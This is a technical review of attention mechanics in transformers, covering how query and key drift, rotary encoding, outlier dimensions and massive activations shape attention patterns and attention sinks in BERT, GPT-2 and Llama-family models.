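This example has two queries, $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and three keys, A $= (5, 3)$, B $= (5, 1)$ and C $= (8, 2)$. The mean query is $(1, 0)$ and the mean key is $(6, 2)$. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is omitted to keep the numbers simple.

| | Query 1: A | B | C | Query 2: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\bar q \cdot \bar k$ | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $\tilde q_i \cdot \bar k$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
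| $\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j$ (unary) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| $\tilde q_i \cdot \tilde k_j$ (pairwise) | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit | 8 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Weight | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 |

Both queries give C about 87% of the weight, because C is further along the direction of the mean query than A and B. The pairwise term only decides which of A and B comes second. Three changes to the vectors show what matters:

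| Change | Weights for query 1 (A, B, C) | Weights for query 2 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 100 to the first entry of every key | 0.117, 0.016, 0.867 | 0.016, 0.117, 0.867 |
| Double the first entry of both queries | 0.007, 0.001, 0.992 | 0.001, 0.007, 0.992 |
| Lower the first entry of C from 8 to 5 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 0.090, 0.665, 0.245 |

Adding 100 to every key raises the product of the two means from 6 to 106 without changing the attention weights. Doubling the drift of the queries sharpens attention because it doubles the unary term. If C has the same first entry as the other keys, the unary term is zero and the vertical pattern disappears. The queries still drift, but the keys no longer differ in the direction of that drift.

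### From a large dimension to a gap

The same reasoning applies to a single dimension of the hidden state. Let $x_{jm}$ be the value of dimension $m$ for token $j$ in the vector that enters the attention block, after any normalization, and let $w_m$ be row $m$ of the key matrix $W^K$. Through the keys, this dimension contributes the following to the gap between tokens $j$ and $l$:

$$\frac{(x_{jm} - x_{lm})\,(q_i \cdot w_m)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

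If the dimension has the value 30 for every token, the difference is zero and the dimension cannot select a token through the keys, however large the value is. If the value is 30 for 511 tokens and 10 for one token, the difference is −20, and the head reaches the gap of 8.4 when the factor $q_i \cdot w_m/\sqrt{d_k}$ is −0.42. An ordinary dimension in which the token differs by 1 would need a factor 20 times as large. A dimension with large differences between tokens can therefore produce sharp attention with small weights.

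A dimension that has the same value for all tokens can still affect attention through the queries. It adds the same vector to every query, and this vector becomes part of $\bar q$ and strengthens the unary term if something else makes the keys differ in that direction. This may partly explain why the nearly constant dimension that Nazari and colleagues removed was so important for the attention weights. RMSNorm can also make a constant dimension vary across tokens, because it shrinks the dimension at tokens with massive activations.

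### A random drift in an untrained block

Godey and colleagues tested how drift affects attention in a single untrained BERT block, with weights randomly initialized the way BERT's are. They drew 16 sequences of 512 random token embeddings, chose a random direction, and added a vector of length $N$ in that direction to every embedding. They then measured attention for larger and larger $N$.

As $N$ grew, queries and keys became longer and the logits moved away from zero. The logits became negative in the plotted example, but other random initializations made them positive. Attention became sharper, with a higher maximum weight and a lower minimum weight in each row. The effect was small for short bias vectors. The average cosine similarity of the block's outputs was slightly higher than that of its inputs at every $N$. At one value of $N$, inputs and outputs had the same average length, which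 was roughly the length of the hidden states in a trained BERT.

The expansion explains why attention sharpened. With $M = W^Q W^{K\top}$ and a bias vector $b$, and leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the logit is

$$(x_i + b)\,M\,(x_j + b)^\top = x_i M x_j^\top + b M x_j^\top + x_i M b^\top + b M b^\top$$

The term $b M b^\top$ grows with $N^2$, so for large $N$ it dominates the logits and shifts them all together. The direction of the shift depends on the random weights, which fits the observation that it varied between initializations. But for a given query, both $b M b^\top$ and $x_i M b^\top$ are the same for every key, so neither can sharpen attention. The only growing term that differs between keys is $b M x_j^\top$, which combines the drift in the queries with the content of the keys and grows in proportion to $N$. It should produce vertical stripes in the attention map, with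 all queries favoring the same tokens. Godey and colleagues report how sharp the attention became, but not whether it had this pattern, so the prediction remains untested.

The experiment involves drift but no outlier dimension, because a random direction spreads the bias over all 768 dimensions. The random weights don't favor any coordinate, so a bias of the same length in a single dimension should have about the same effect. For trained models, Godey and colleagues cite Puccetti and colleagues for the claim that outlier dimensions are involved in strong attention patterns, but did not measure outlier dimensions themselves.

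An untrained block also cannot show what happens during training. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, an earlier version that had only this experiment, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) noted that training might instead favor sharp attention, which would then cause the drift.

### Queries and keys during training

For the later version, the researchers examined the saved checkpoints of one of the MultiBERTs, BERT models that Google trained from different random starting points. They ran 128 samples of Wikipedia text through each checkpoint and computed the mean query and mean key of every head.

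In almost all heads, the two means came to point in either the same direction or opposite directions. The cosine between them tended to rise in the first layers and become negative in the last ones. In one example, the means began moving in the same direction within the first few steps, while in another they began moving in opposite directions after 8% of training. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the cosine between two random vectors with 64 entries is usually between −0.25 and 0.25. Models trained from other starting points showed similar trends.

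The product of the means grew in magnitude over the same period, and the average entropy of attention fell in every layer. Godey and colleagues conclude that the aligned drifts make the products of queries and keys larger, which allows sharper attention.

This explanation does not work as stated, because the product of the means, $\bar q \cdot \bar k$, is one of the terms that the softmax cancels. It could grow a hundredfold without changing the entropy. The fall in entropy must come from the unary term, the pairwise term or both, and the experiment did not measure them separately.

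The alignment of the means can still play a part. Suppose the keys point in roughly the same direction but differ in length, so that key $j$ is about $(1 + \varepsilon_j)\,\bar k$. Its unary term is then

$$\bar q \cdot \tilde k_j = \varepsilon_j\,(\bar q \cdot \bar k)$$

If $\bar q \cdot \bar k/\sqrt{d_k}$ is 42, a key that is 20% longer than average scores 8.4 higher than an average key, which is enough to give it 90% of the weight among 512 tokens. If the means were at right angles, the same difference in length would not raise its score. The product of the means therefore determines how much a difference along the drift changes the scores, but it sharpens attention only if the keys differ in that direction.

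Godey and colleagues present these results as correlations and acknowledge not having shown that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys. The expansion supports their caution, because the pairwise term can produce sharp attention even when both means are zero.

### The unary term in trained models

In *Q-Filters*, Godey, Devoto and colleagues (2025) studied Llama models. They acknowledge that the earlier work did not clearly explain what the drift means for attention, and they offer an interpretation that matches the unary term. In each head, the mean of the queries was clearly nonzero along only one direction. A key's average logit over all queries should therefore be roughly proportional to its component in that direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, this component was strongly correlated with the average attention a key received.

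Mean queries and mean keys pointed in opposite directions in the vast majority of heads. This explains an earlier observation by Devoto and colleagues that shorter keys tend to receive more attention. If $\bar q \cdot \bar k/\sqrt{d_k}$ is −10, an average key has an average logit of −10, while a key close to zero has a logit of about 0. The keys' shared drift cancels among the ordinary tokens, but the short key lacks that drift and so leads them by about 10.

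The researchers used this to save memory. During text generation, a model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and their method discards those whose keys have the smallest component along the mean query. With the store cut to 1/32 of its size, the model still found a fact hidden in a long text with 99% accuracy. The method takes the direction of the mean query from a separate text sample and does not use the current query, so the result is good evidence that the unary term contains much of the information about which tokens a head will ignore.

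Image models show a similar pattern, which is stronger in deeper layers. In *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026) found that attention in the early layers of DeiT-S, an image classifier, lies mostly near the diagonal of the attention map, while in the last layers it forms a few vertical lines. They gave each head a learned score for every token, added to that token's logit regardless of the query, and continued training. The score came to resemble the token's average logit over all queries, which is the unary term plus a constant. The correlation between the two was about 0.5 in early layers and about 0.98 in the last ones.

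Removing tokens is more informative than that correlation, which alone does not show that the model depends on the term. Herr and colleagues restricted each head to its highest-scoring tokens, keeping 90% of tokens in the first layer and decreasing to 10% in the last. After training under this restriction, DeiT-S classified 78.55% of images correctly, compared with 79.83% for the original model. When they imposed the restriction only after training, accuracy fell from 80.19% to 76.90%. For most images, then, each head can select its tokens independently of the query.

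### Rotary position encoding breaks the cancellation

The argument so far holds only if a vector shared by all keys is still the same for every key when the model computes the dot products with the query. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes this vector vary with position. RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair $l$ by an angle proportional to the token's position, at its own speed $\theta_l$. The dot product therefore also depends on the distance between the two tokens. Two identical keys at different positions are rotated by different angles, so their shared part no longer cancels.

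Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, work out the extreme case, in which all tokens have the same query and the same key before rotation. The logit then depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i - j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

The amplitudes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ come from the shared query and key. In the usual setting for a head with 128 entries, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token. With an amplitude of 10 and a phase of 0, it contributes 10 at distance 0, 5.4 at distance 1, −4.2 at distance 2 and 9.6 at distance 6. The next pair turns by 0.87 radians per token, so with the same amplitude and phase it contributes only 4.6 at distance 6. The sum of many pairs can have a single peak, in which case every token attends to the token a fixed number of positions back. The attention map then shows a diagonal line,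 which Cheng and colleagues call a slash pattern.

Researchers looked for heads in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B that give, on average, at least 10% of their attention to the token at one fixed distance. All three models had such heads for distances below 5, and most of these heads kept at least half of that attention on random tokens. In these heads, the queries before rotation were nearly the same for all tokens, and so were the keys. On average, a single direction accounted for more than 90% of the squared norm of the queries, the keys or both.

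Cheng and colleagues trace this similarity in the first layer to two sources. Qwen2.5 has large learned biases in its queries and keys. Without RoPE, the key bias would not change the attention weights, but RoPE rotates it along with the rest of the key, so its effect depends on distance. In the other two models, the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone around a shared axis (a form of anisotropy), and the heads project them onto that axis. Cheng and colleagues also proved that a small attention-only model trained under similar conditions develops slash patterns. So with RoPE, a shared drift can sharpen attention even if no key stands out, by favoring whichever token is at a certain distance from the query.

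The cancellation still nearly holds in the slowest pairs. The slowest pair of a 128-entry head takes about 54,000 tokens to make a full turn and rotates by only 3 degrees over 512 tokens. Large shared values in that pair add almost the same amount to the logits of all nearby tokens, unless the values are so large that a small rotation changes the logits noticeably.

The difference between fast and slow pairs also affects what heads can use them for. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which RoPE led a model to make little use of some dimensions. In three large language models, the same kind of dimensions did not help with questions about long texts. The proposed reason is that they rotate too strongly to be suitable for finding distant tokens. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and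 colleagues (2025) found a related uneven use of heads. They trained a six-layer model with RoPE to judge the distance between two marked words, and it came to rely almost entirely on one head in the first layer to locate them. Removing that head lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing others had a negligible effect.

### Massive values in queries and keys

Queries and keys also have outlier dimensions. In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured each dimension of a head's queries by its L2 norm over all the tokens in a text. They call a dimension a massive value if its norm is more than five times the average in that head, and they apply the same test to keys. Massive values differ from massive activations, which occur in the hidden states of a few tokens.

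Massive values occurred at similar positions in different heads, starting in the first layer. They appeared in queries and keys but not in values, mostly in the slowly rotating pairs. Jin and colleagues found them in every RoPE model they examined, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models, but not in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE. They conclude that RoPE causes the pattern. The comparison suggests this, but the models also differ in other ways. The pattern looked almost the same before and after the rotation, so it must be in the learned weights, and RoPE could only have caused it by influencing training.

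To test what massive values do, the researchers replaced the largest entry in each head's queries and keys with the average of all entries. They did this only while the model processed the prompt, not while it generated the answer.

| Model | Math problems (GSM8K) | Finding a 12-digit key in the prompt | Film reviews (IMDB) | Facts about cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 81.3% → 15.1% | 100% → 0% | 94.7% → 1.8% | 99.7% → 76.4% |
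| Llama3-8B | 76.9% → 4.0% | 100% → 0% | 95.4% → 11.0% | 99.4% → 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6% → 16.1% | 100% → 1% | 96.8% → 6.5% | 97.7% → 81.5% |

Replacing other entries changed these scores by at most 2.7 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values matter mainly for using information in the prompt, and much less for recalling facts from training. In another test, they added a false statement to the prompt, for example that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and asked whether New York was still in the United States. The intact models answered about half of these questions correctly, and the models without massive values did better, apparently because they ignored the false statement.

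Massive values are clearly important to these models, but the experiment does not show what they contribute. It replaced each massive value with the average over all entries, not the usual value of that entry, which removed any constant part along with any information about the text. The scores on film reviews are also far below 50%, which is roughly what a model should score if it misunderstood the reviews but still answered "positive" or "negative", so many of the answers were probably unusable. Replacing each massive value with its own entry's average would separate the two explanations. Performance would recover if the models need the constant, either through the mean query or through the rotation, but not if they need the differences between tokens in these entries.

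## What ties outlier dimensions to attention patterns in BERT and early large models?

In BERT, the tokens that most other tokens attend to tend to have unusual values in dimensions 308 and 381. In one published example, BERT's vertical attention patterns disappear when researchers set these dimensions to zero. In larger models, zeroing the outlier dimensions roughly halves the largest attention weight. Outlier dimensions therefore help sharpen attention in these larger models, and probably in BERT. It is less clear whether they do so by marking particular tokens or by supplying a constant that the attention heads depend on.

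### Vertical patterns in BERT

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Most passages had 128 tokens, including two [SEP] tokens that would together get about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly. In layers 6 to 10, they got more than half. Heads in earlier layers often favored [CLS], and heads in the deepest layers favored periods and commas. BERT's training never masks [CLS] or [SEP], and periods and commas are the most common tokens in the data apart from "the".

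The researchers thought that a head probably attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply. One head in layer 8, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to [SEP]. Gradients support this explanation, because from layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, a small change in that attention hardly affects BERT's predictions. The researchers had also considered whether [SEP] collects information about a whole passage for other heads to read. [SEP] would then attend broadly to the passage, but more than 90% of its attention went to itself and the other [SEP].

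In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 attention maps from fine-tuned BERT models by hand into five classes: vertical, diagonal, a mix of the two, blocks within a sentence, and irregular. About 30% were purely vertical. They had suspected that some vertical stripes would fall on meaningful words, so they measured attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negations. A few heads did pay more attention to nouns, objects or negations after fine-tuning, but this attention was negligible compared with that to [CLS] and [SEP]. They concluded that the stripes generally come from pre-training, not from the task. They did not measure attention to punctuation, so their result does not conflict with the finding about periods and commas.

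### The stripes with and without outliers

Research on running BERT in 8-bit arithmetic provided an early link between these stripes and outliers. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) noticed that extreme values in BERT's deeper layers occurred in a few dimensions and often at [SEP]. They then examined one head in layer 11 on one input, where most tokens attended to [SEP]. When they split each query-key dot product into its 64 terms, the same few terms determined the result. They suggested that outliers in the hidden states cause these extreme terms. But each entry of a query or key combines all 768 dimensions of a hidden state, so the extreme terms alone are not enough to identify which dimensions they come from.

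Puccetti and colleagues went further and removed the outliers from BERT-base. They first drew the attention maps of all 12 heads in layer 10 for a pair of MNLI sentences about the ancient Egyptian capitals Thebes and Memphis. When they zeroed dimensions 308 and 381 at the end of every layer and redrew the maps, the vertical stripes disappeared.

Diagonal lines stood out more than before. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the diagonals are also present in the intact model, and that the softmax makes them more visible once the stripes are gone. Each row's weights must sum to one, so if a stripe that takes 80% of the weight disappears, the remaining weights grow fivefold on average. The clearer diagonals therefore do not mean that the heads had learned to attend to neighboring tokens instead.

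The maps come from a single input, and the removal also alters the outputs of the nine layers before layer 10 and makes the model far worse at predicting hidden tokens. The stripes may vanish because the heads in layer 10 depend on dimensions 308 and 381 to identify [SEP], or because the earlier layers no longer give [SEP] the hidden state that those heads respond to. The surviving diagonals are some evidence against a general breakdown, although attention to a neighboring token may depend on position information that is harder to destroy. Puccetti and colleagues compared the maps only with those of the intact model. It would help to compare them with maps from a model damaged about as badly in some other way.

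They also hypothesize that BERT does so badly on tasks without its outliers because losing the stripes leaves it unable to focus on the special tokens. This is compatible with the finding that attention to [SEP] hardly affects BERT's predictions, because that finding concerns small changes in attention. If a stripe disappears entirely, the head has to spread most of its attention over ordinary words, and may add information to tokens where it used to add almost nothing.

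### A correlation over 1,500 sequences

To see whether the example was typical, Puccetti and colleagues ran 1,500 sequences of Wikipedia text through BERT. For each head, they calculated how much attention token $j$ receives on average from all $n$ tokens in its sequence:

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{ij}$$

A token under a vertical stripe has a high $\bar a_j$. For each head, they then computed the Pearson correlation between $\bar a_j$ and the token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 separately. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, they obtained 144 correlations per dimension. As a control, they averaged the correlations for ten randomly chosen dimensions.

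The correlations for dimensions 308 and 381 were on average much higher than those for the random dimensions, which were about zero. For dimension 308, the correlation was already high in the early layers, except the first, and fell toward the end of the model. For dimension 381, it rose around layers 4 and 5 and vanished in the last layer. RoBERTa's two outlier dimensions behaved similarly. In a BERT fine-tuned on MNLI, the correlations stayed high near the input and were lower near the output, but still above those for random dimensions.

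Some heads in the first and last layers had negative correlations, which Puccetti and colleagues had not expected. They propose that vertical patterns are rarer in the early layers and that the outliers matter less in the final ones. This would explain weak correlations, but not negative ones. A better explanation might be that they correlated attention with signed values. The main text refers to the magnitude of the hidden-state values, but the appendix describes using the value itself. If they kept the sign, then in a layer where the dimension is mostly negative, a negative correlation would mean that tokens with larger magnitudes receive more attention. This is possible at least for the early layers, because dimension 308 has a large negative bias in layer 1.

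The random control is also weaker than it looks, because positive and negative correlations cancel when averaged. Ten dimensions with correlations of magnitude 0.3 and random signs would typically have an average of magnitude only about 0.1. The distribution of correlations for single random dimensions would have shown more clearly how unusual dimensions 308 and 381 are.

Special tokens could produce much of the correlation on their own, since they receive a great deal of attention and differ from words in many ways. Puccetti and colleagues so repeated the analysis without [CLS] and [SEP]. The correlations were weaker and varied more from head to head, but the overall pattern remained, and the correlations were still visible in the final layers. The relationship therefore extends beyond the two special tokens, though the remaining tokens include the periods and commas that heads in deep layers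 attend to heavily.

### Frequency as a common cause

A token's value in an outlier dimension and the attention it receives could be correlated because both depend on how common the token is. *Outlier Suppression* (2022) reports that dimensions 308 and 381 are large for almost all tokens in a BERT fine-tuned on film reviews, but even more extreme for [SEP], [CLS], punctuation and frequent words such as "the" and "of". *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) reports that more than 97% of the extreme values in the feed-forward outputs of BERT's layers 10 and 11 fall on [SEP], periods and commas. These values were most common in dimension 180, not 308 or 381, so this result concerns different outliers, but they occur on largely the same tokens that attract attention.

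In BERT, the correlation between a token's frequency and its value in an outlier dimension peaks at about 0.5. If frequency correlated equally strongly with attention, and nothing else linked attention to the outlier values, the two would still correlate at $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Puccetti and colleagues note that the attention correlations change across layers much as the frequency correlations do.

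Comparing different occurrences of the same word would remove the effect of word frequency. If the occurrences of "the" with larger values in dimension 381 also received more attention, frequency could not explain the correlation. It would still be unclear which causes the other, because attention also shapes the hidden states of later layers.

### Larger models

Dettmers and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on ten models that predict the next token. They set the outlier dimensions to zero in the vectors that enter a layer's attention projections, and compared the largest attention weight with its usual value. They tested each layer separately, passing on the original attention weights so that errors could not build up across layers. In a second experiment, they let the changes spread through the model and measured perplexity.

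Removing the outlier dimensions lowered the largest attention weight from about 40% to about 20% on average and raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. Removing seven random dimensions instead lowered the largest weight by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%. The table gives each model's results and the median value of its most common outlier.

| Model | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Median value | Largest weight, intact | Largest weight, outliers removed |
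|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 1 | −7 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2 | 345 million | 2 | 7 | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-2 | 762 million | 2 | −6 | 41% | 18% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 2 | −9 | 41% | 25% |
| Meta | 125 million | 2 | −23 | 32% | 24% |
| Meta | 1.3 billion | 4 | −21 | 39% | 15% |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 5 | −16 | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 6 | −17 | 55% | 10% |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 6 | −40 | 35% | 13% |
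| Meta | 13 billion | 7 | −58 | 37% | 16% |

The largest attention weight falls in every model, but the size of the fall does not depend predictably on the size of the outliers. It falls by 21 percentage points in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the median is −58, and by 26 points in the smallest GPT-2, where a single dimension with a median of −7 accounts for the fall. This fits the softmax, in which a large value affects the weights only through the differences it creates between logits.

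These drops correspond to moderate changes in the logits. Attention would fall from 37% to 16% if the favored token's lead over the others shrank by about 1.1, and GPT-J's drop from 55% to 10% corresponds to about 2.4. These figures are rough because the percentages are averages. Other dimensions must also contribute to sharp attention, since attention remains far from uniform without the outliers. In a text of 2,048 tokens, uniform attention from the last token would give each token about 0.05%.

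Dettmers and colleagues tested each layer separately, so damage in earlier layers cannot explain the fall in the largest attention weight, though it might explain the vanished stripes in BERT. The value vectors cannot explain the fall either, because attention weights depend only on queries and keys. However, the largest weight measures only how sharp attention is, so it doesn't distinguish a head that attends to the previous token from one that forms a vertical stripe.

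The experiment also removes the constant part of each outlier, not just its variation. In the 6.7-billion model, half of the most common outlier's values lie between −44 and −35, so zero is far outside its usual range. A constant in the keys cancels in the softmax (except in GPT-J, the only one of the ten models with rotary position encoding), but a constant in the queries does not. Attention may therefore become less sharp because the queries lose a constant, even if the outlier dimensions do little to distinguish one token from another.

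### Changing only the keys

Removing a dimension from only the input to the keys avoids this ambiguity. In a model without rotary encoding, setting the dimension to zero in that input gives exactly the same attention weights as setting it to its mean, so any change in attention must come from differences between tokens.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured how a few dimensions affect attention in the smallest GPT-2, which has no rotary encoding. The study used 300 texts of 40 tokens each, a mix of film reviews, math problems and computer code. Tokens in the second half of a text gave 56.3% of their attention to the first token, averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11. Zeroing the key weights applied to dimensions 138, 378 and 447 lowered that share to 36.7%, while doing the same for three random dimensions left it at 56.3%. So in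 GPT-2, a few dimensions help most tokens attend to the same token, partly through the keys.

This experiment does not isolate each layer, because changing attention in one layer also changes the input to the next. Ran-Milo and colleagues also chose the three dimensions in which the first token's position signal is extreme. The experiment therefore concerns massive activations, and its result can't be assumed to hold for outlier dimensions.

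The closest evidence for outlier dimensions comes from Nazari and colleagues, whose model depended far more on the constant value of such a dimension than on its variation. But they changed queries and keys together, and they measured perplexity instead of where the attention went.

In an early BERT experiment from *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva and colleagues also zeroed rows of the query, key and value matrices at the outlier positions and found no significant change in performance. By their description, however, zeroing a row removes one entry of the output and leaves the input intact. In the joined query vectors, entry 308 belongs only to the fifth head and entry 381 only to the sixth. All 12 heads could still read dimensions 308 and 381 of the hidden state, so the experiment does not test whether attention depends on them.

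BERT's weights give some indication of what a proper test might find. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured how strongly each attention matrix reads from or writes to each dimension of the residual stream. They flagged a dimension if its weights had a norm more than four standard deviations above the average for that matrix. Dimension 381 stood out in the query weights of 7 layers and the key weights of 8. Dimension 308 stood out in the attention output weights of 8 layers, but never in the query or key weights.

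These weights suggest that attention reads mainly from dimension 381 and writes mainly to dimension 308. If so, removing 381 from the keys, one layer at a time, should weaken the stripes on [SEP] more than removing 308. This prediction is uncertain because a dimension with very large values can influence the logits even through weights of ordinary size. None of these studies ran this removal test in BERT.

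## How do massive activations produce attention sinks in large language models?

In many large language models, most attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever that token is. This pattern is called an attention sink. The first token usually also has massive activations, and researchers have traced most of the steps by which these produce the sink. An early feed-forward block writes huge values into a few dimensions of the token's hidden state. Normalization then shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing, which gives the token nearly the same key in every text. In many heads, the queries of the other tokens match this key more strongly than any other. Researchers still disagree about what triggers the huge values. Sinks can also form in other ways, since some models have them without massive activations.

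### Attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to shrink the store of keys and values that a model keeps while generating text. The obvious way is to keep only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. On a long book, LLaMA2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only those of the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept those of the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

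Attention maps of LLaMA2-7B suggest why deleting the first token harms the model even if the token's content is irrelevant. Above the first two layers, heads throughout the model attend heavily to this token. When it is deleted, the weights of all the other tokens grow to make up for it. If it held 90% of the attention, they grow tenfold.

When Xiao and colleagues also replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60, almost as low as with the original tokens. So the position of these tokens matters much more than their meaning. They argue that the softmax forces a head to assign its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and that the first tokens suit this purpose because nearly all later tokens can attend to them. This explains why a sink could be useful to a model, but not how the model makes one token attract so much attention.

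Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention sinks fall on the tokens with massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 on, attention concentrates on exactly the tokens that carry them, including the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, only the first token carries massive activations, and it is the only sink.

In these layers, many attention logits between ordinary tokens are negative, but the logit is slightly positive when the key belongs to a token with massive activations. The sink doesn't need an especially high logit, because the other logits in the row are low.

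### Huge values written early and canceled late

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through the model block by block. They call a token with massive activations a spike token and the affected dimensions spike channels. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so blocks 1 and 2 make up the first layer, and every even-numbered block is a feed-forward block.

| Model | Blocks | Blocks that write the huge values | Blocks that cancel them |
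|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70 and 72 |

Before block 4 of Llama 2 7B, the first token's hidden state is about as large as any other token's. Block 4 then adds extreme values to its spike channels, and these values stay in the residual stream. Later blocks also write to these channels, but typically with values a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, block 62 outputs values about as large as block 4's but with the opposite sign, and the hidden state returns to its normal range.

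The cancellation is probably necessary for predicting the second token. The model predicts it from the first token's hidden state, after a final normalization. If the huge values remained, that normalization would shrink the values in the other dimensions to nearly zero, and the model would make nearly the same prediction after any first token.

### How a feed-forward block produces a spike

The feed-forward blocks of these models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same input. Let $\tilde h$ be the normalized hidden state, and let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the weights with which intermediate neuron $i$ computes its two projections. With $D_{ki}$ for the weight from this neuron to output dimension $k$, the output is

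$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\;\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot \tilde h)\,(u_i \cdot \tilde h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed that for the spike tokens of Llama 2 7B, SiLU barely changes the gate projections as a whole. They therefore replaced $\text{SiLU}(x)$ with $x$, which turns the output into a quadratic form:

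$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot \tilde h)(u_i \cdot \tilde h) = \tilde h^\top S_k\, \tilde h, \qquad S_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i D_{ki}\left(g_i u_i^\top + u_i g_i^\top\right)$$

Any symmetric matrix such as $S_k$ is a sum of terms $\lambda\, s s^\top$, where each $s$ is an eigenvector of length 1 and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. For most output dimensions, no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is far larger than the rest, so we can drop the other terms. Because $\tilde h$ has length $\sqrt d$ after RMSNorm, its projection onto $s$ is $\sqrt d \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. This gives

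$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\, \cos^2\theta$$

(The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda_k \sqrt d \cos\theta$, which omits the square.) In a model with 4,096 dimensions, $\cos^2\theta$ for a random direction averages 1/4,096, so a typical token produces an output of about $\lambda_k$. A token whose hidden state points exactly along $s$ produces 4,096 times as much, and one at 60 degrees to $s$ still produces 1,024 times as much. Without the square, perfect alignment would increase the output only 64-fold.

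All the spike channels of a model have nearly the same eigenvector $s$. A token that aligns with $s$ therefore triggers them all at once, and their values are in the same ratio as their eigenvalues. Measurements by Sun, Chen and colleagues fit this account. Over 100 texts, the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0. Each standard deviation is 5.5% of the magnitude of its mean, as we would expect if a common factor, $\cos^2\theta$, causes the variation in both.

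A single neuron can create such a matrix if $g_i$ and $u_i$ are nearly parallel and $D_{ki}$ is large. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a neuron of this kind in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. This neuron, number 7890, has very large weights in both its gate and up projections, and it writes mainly to a few dimensions, including spike channel 2533. Only the first token both opened its gate and produced a very large value in its up projection.

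### Why the first token triggers it

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. At least 98.4% became spike tokens there, with 99.65% in Llama 2 7B. The same items rarely became spike tokens at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters, whose embeddings had hardly changed since the start of training.

Position matters because of the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head, and the attention block reduces to one fixed matrix:

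$$\text{Attention}(\tilde h_1) = \tilde h_1 \sum_{\text{heads}} W^V W^O$$

Here $W^O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The matrix is the same for every text, and according to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, it moves the first token's hidden state toward the trigger direction $s$. A later token instead receives a mixture of values from several tokens.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation on Llama 2 7B by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier token. That token then became an attention sink. Having an attention output that includes nothing from other tokens is therefore enough to make a token a sink, even if it is not first in the sequence.

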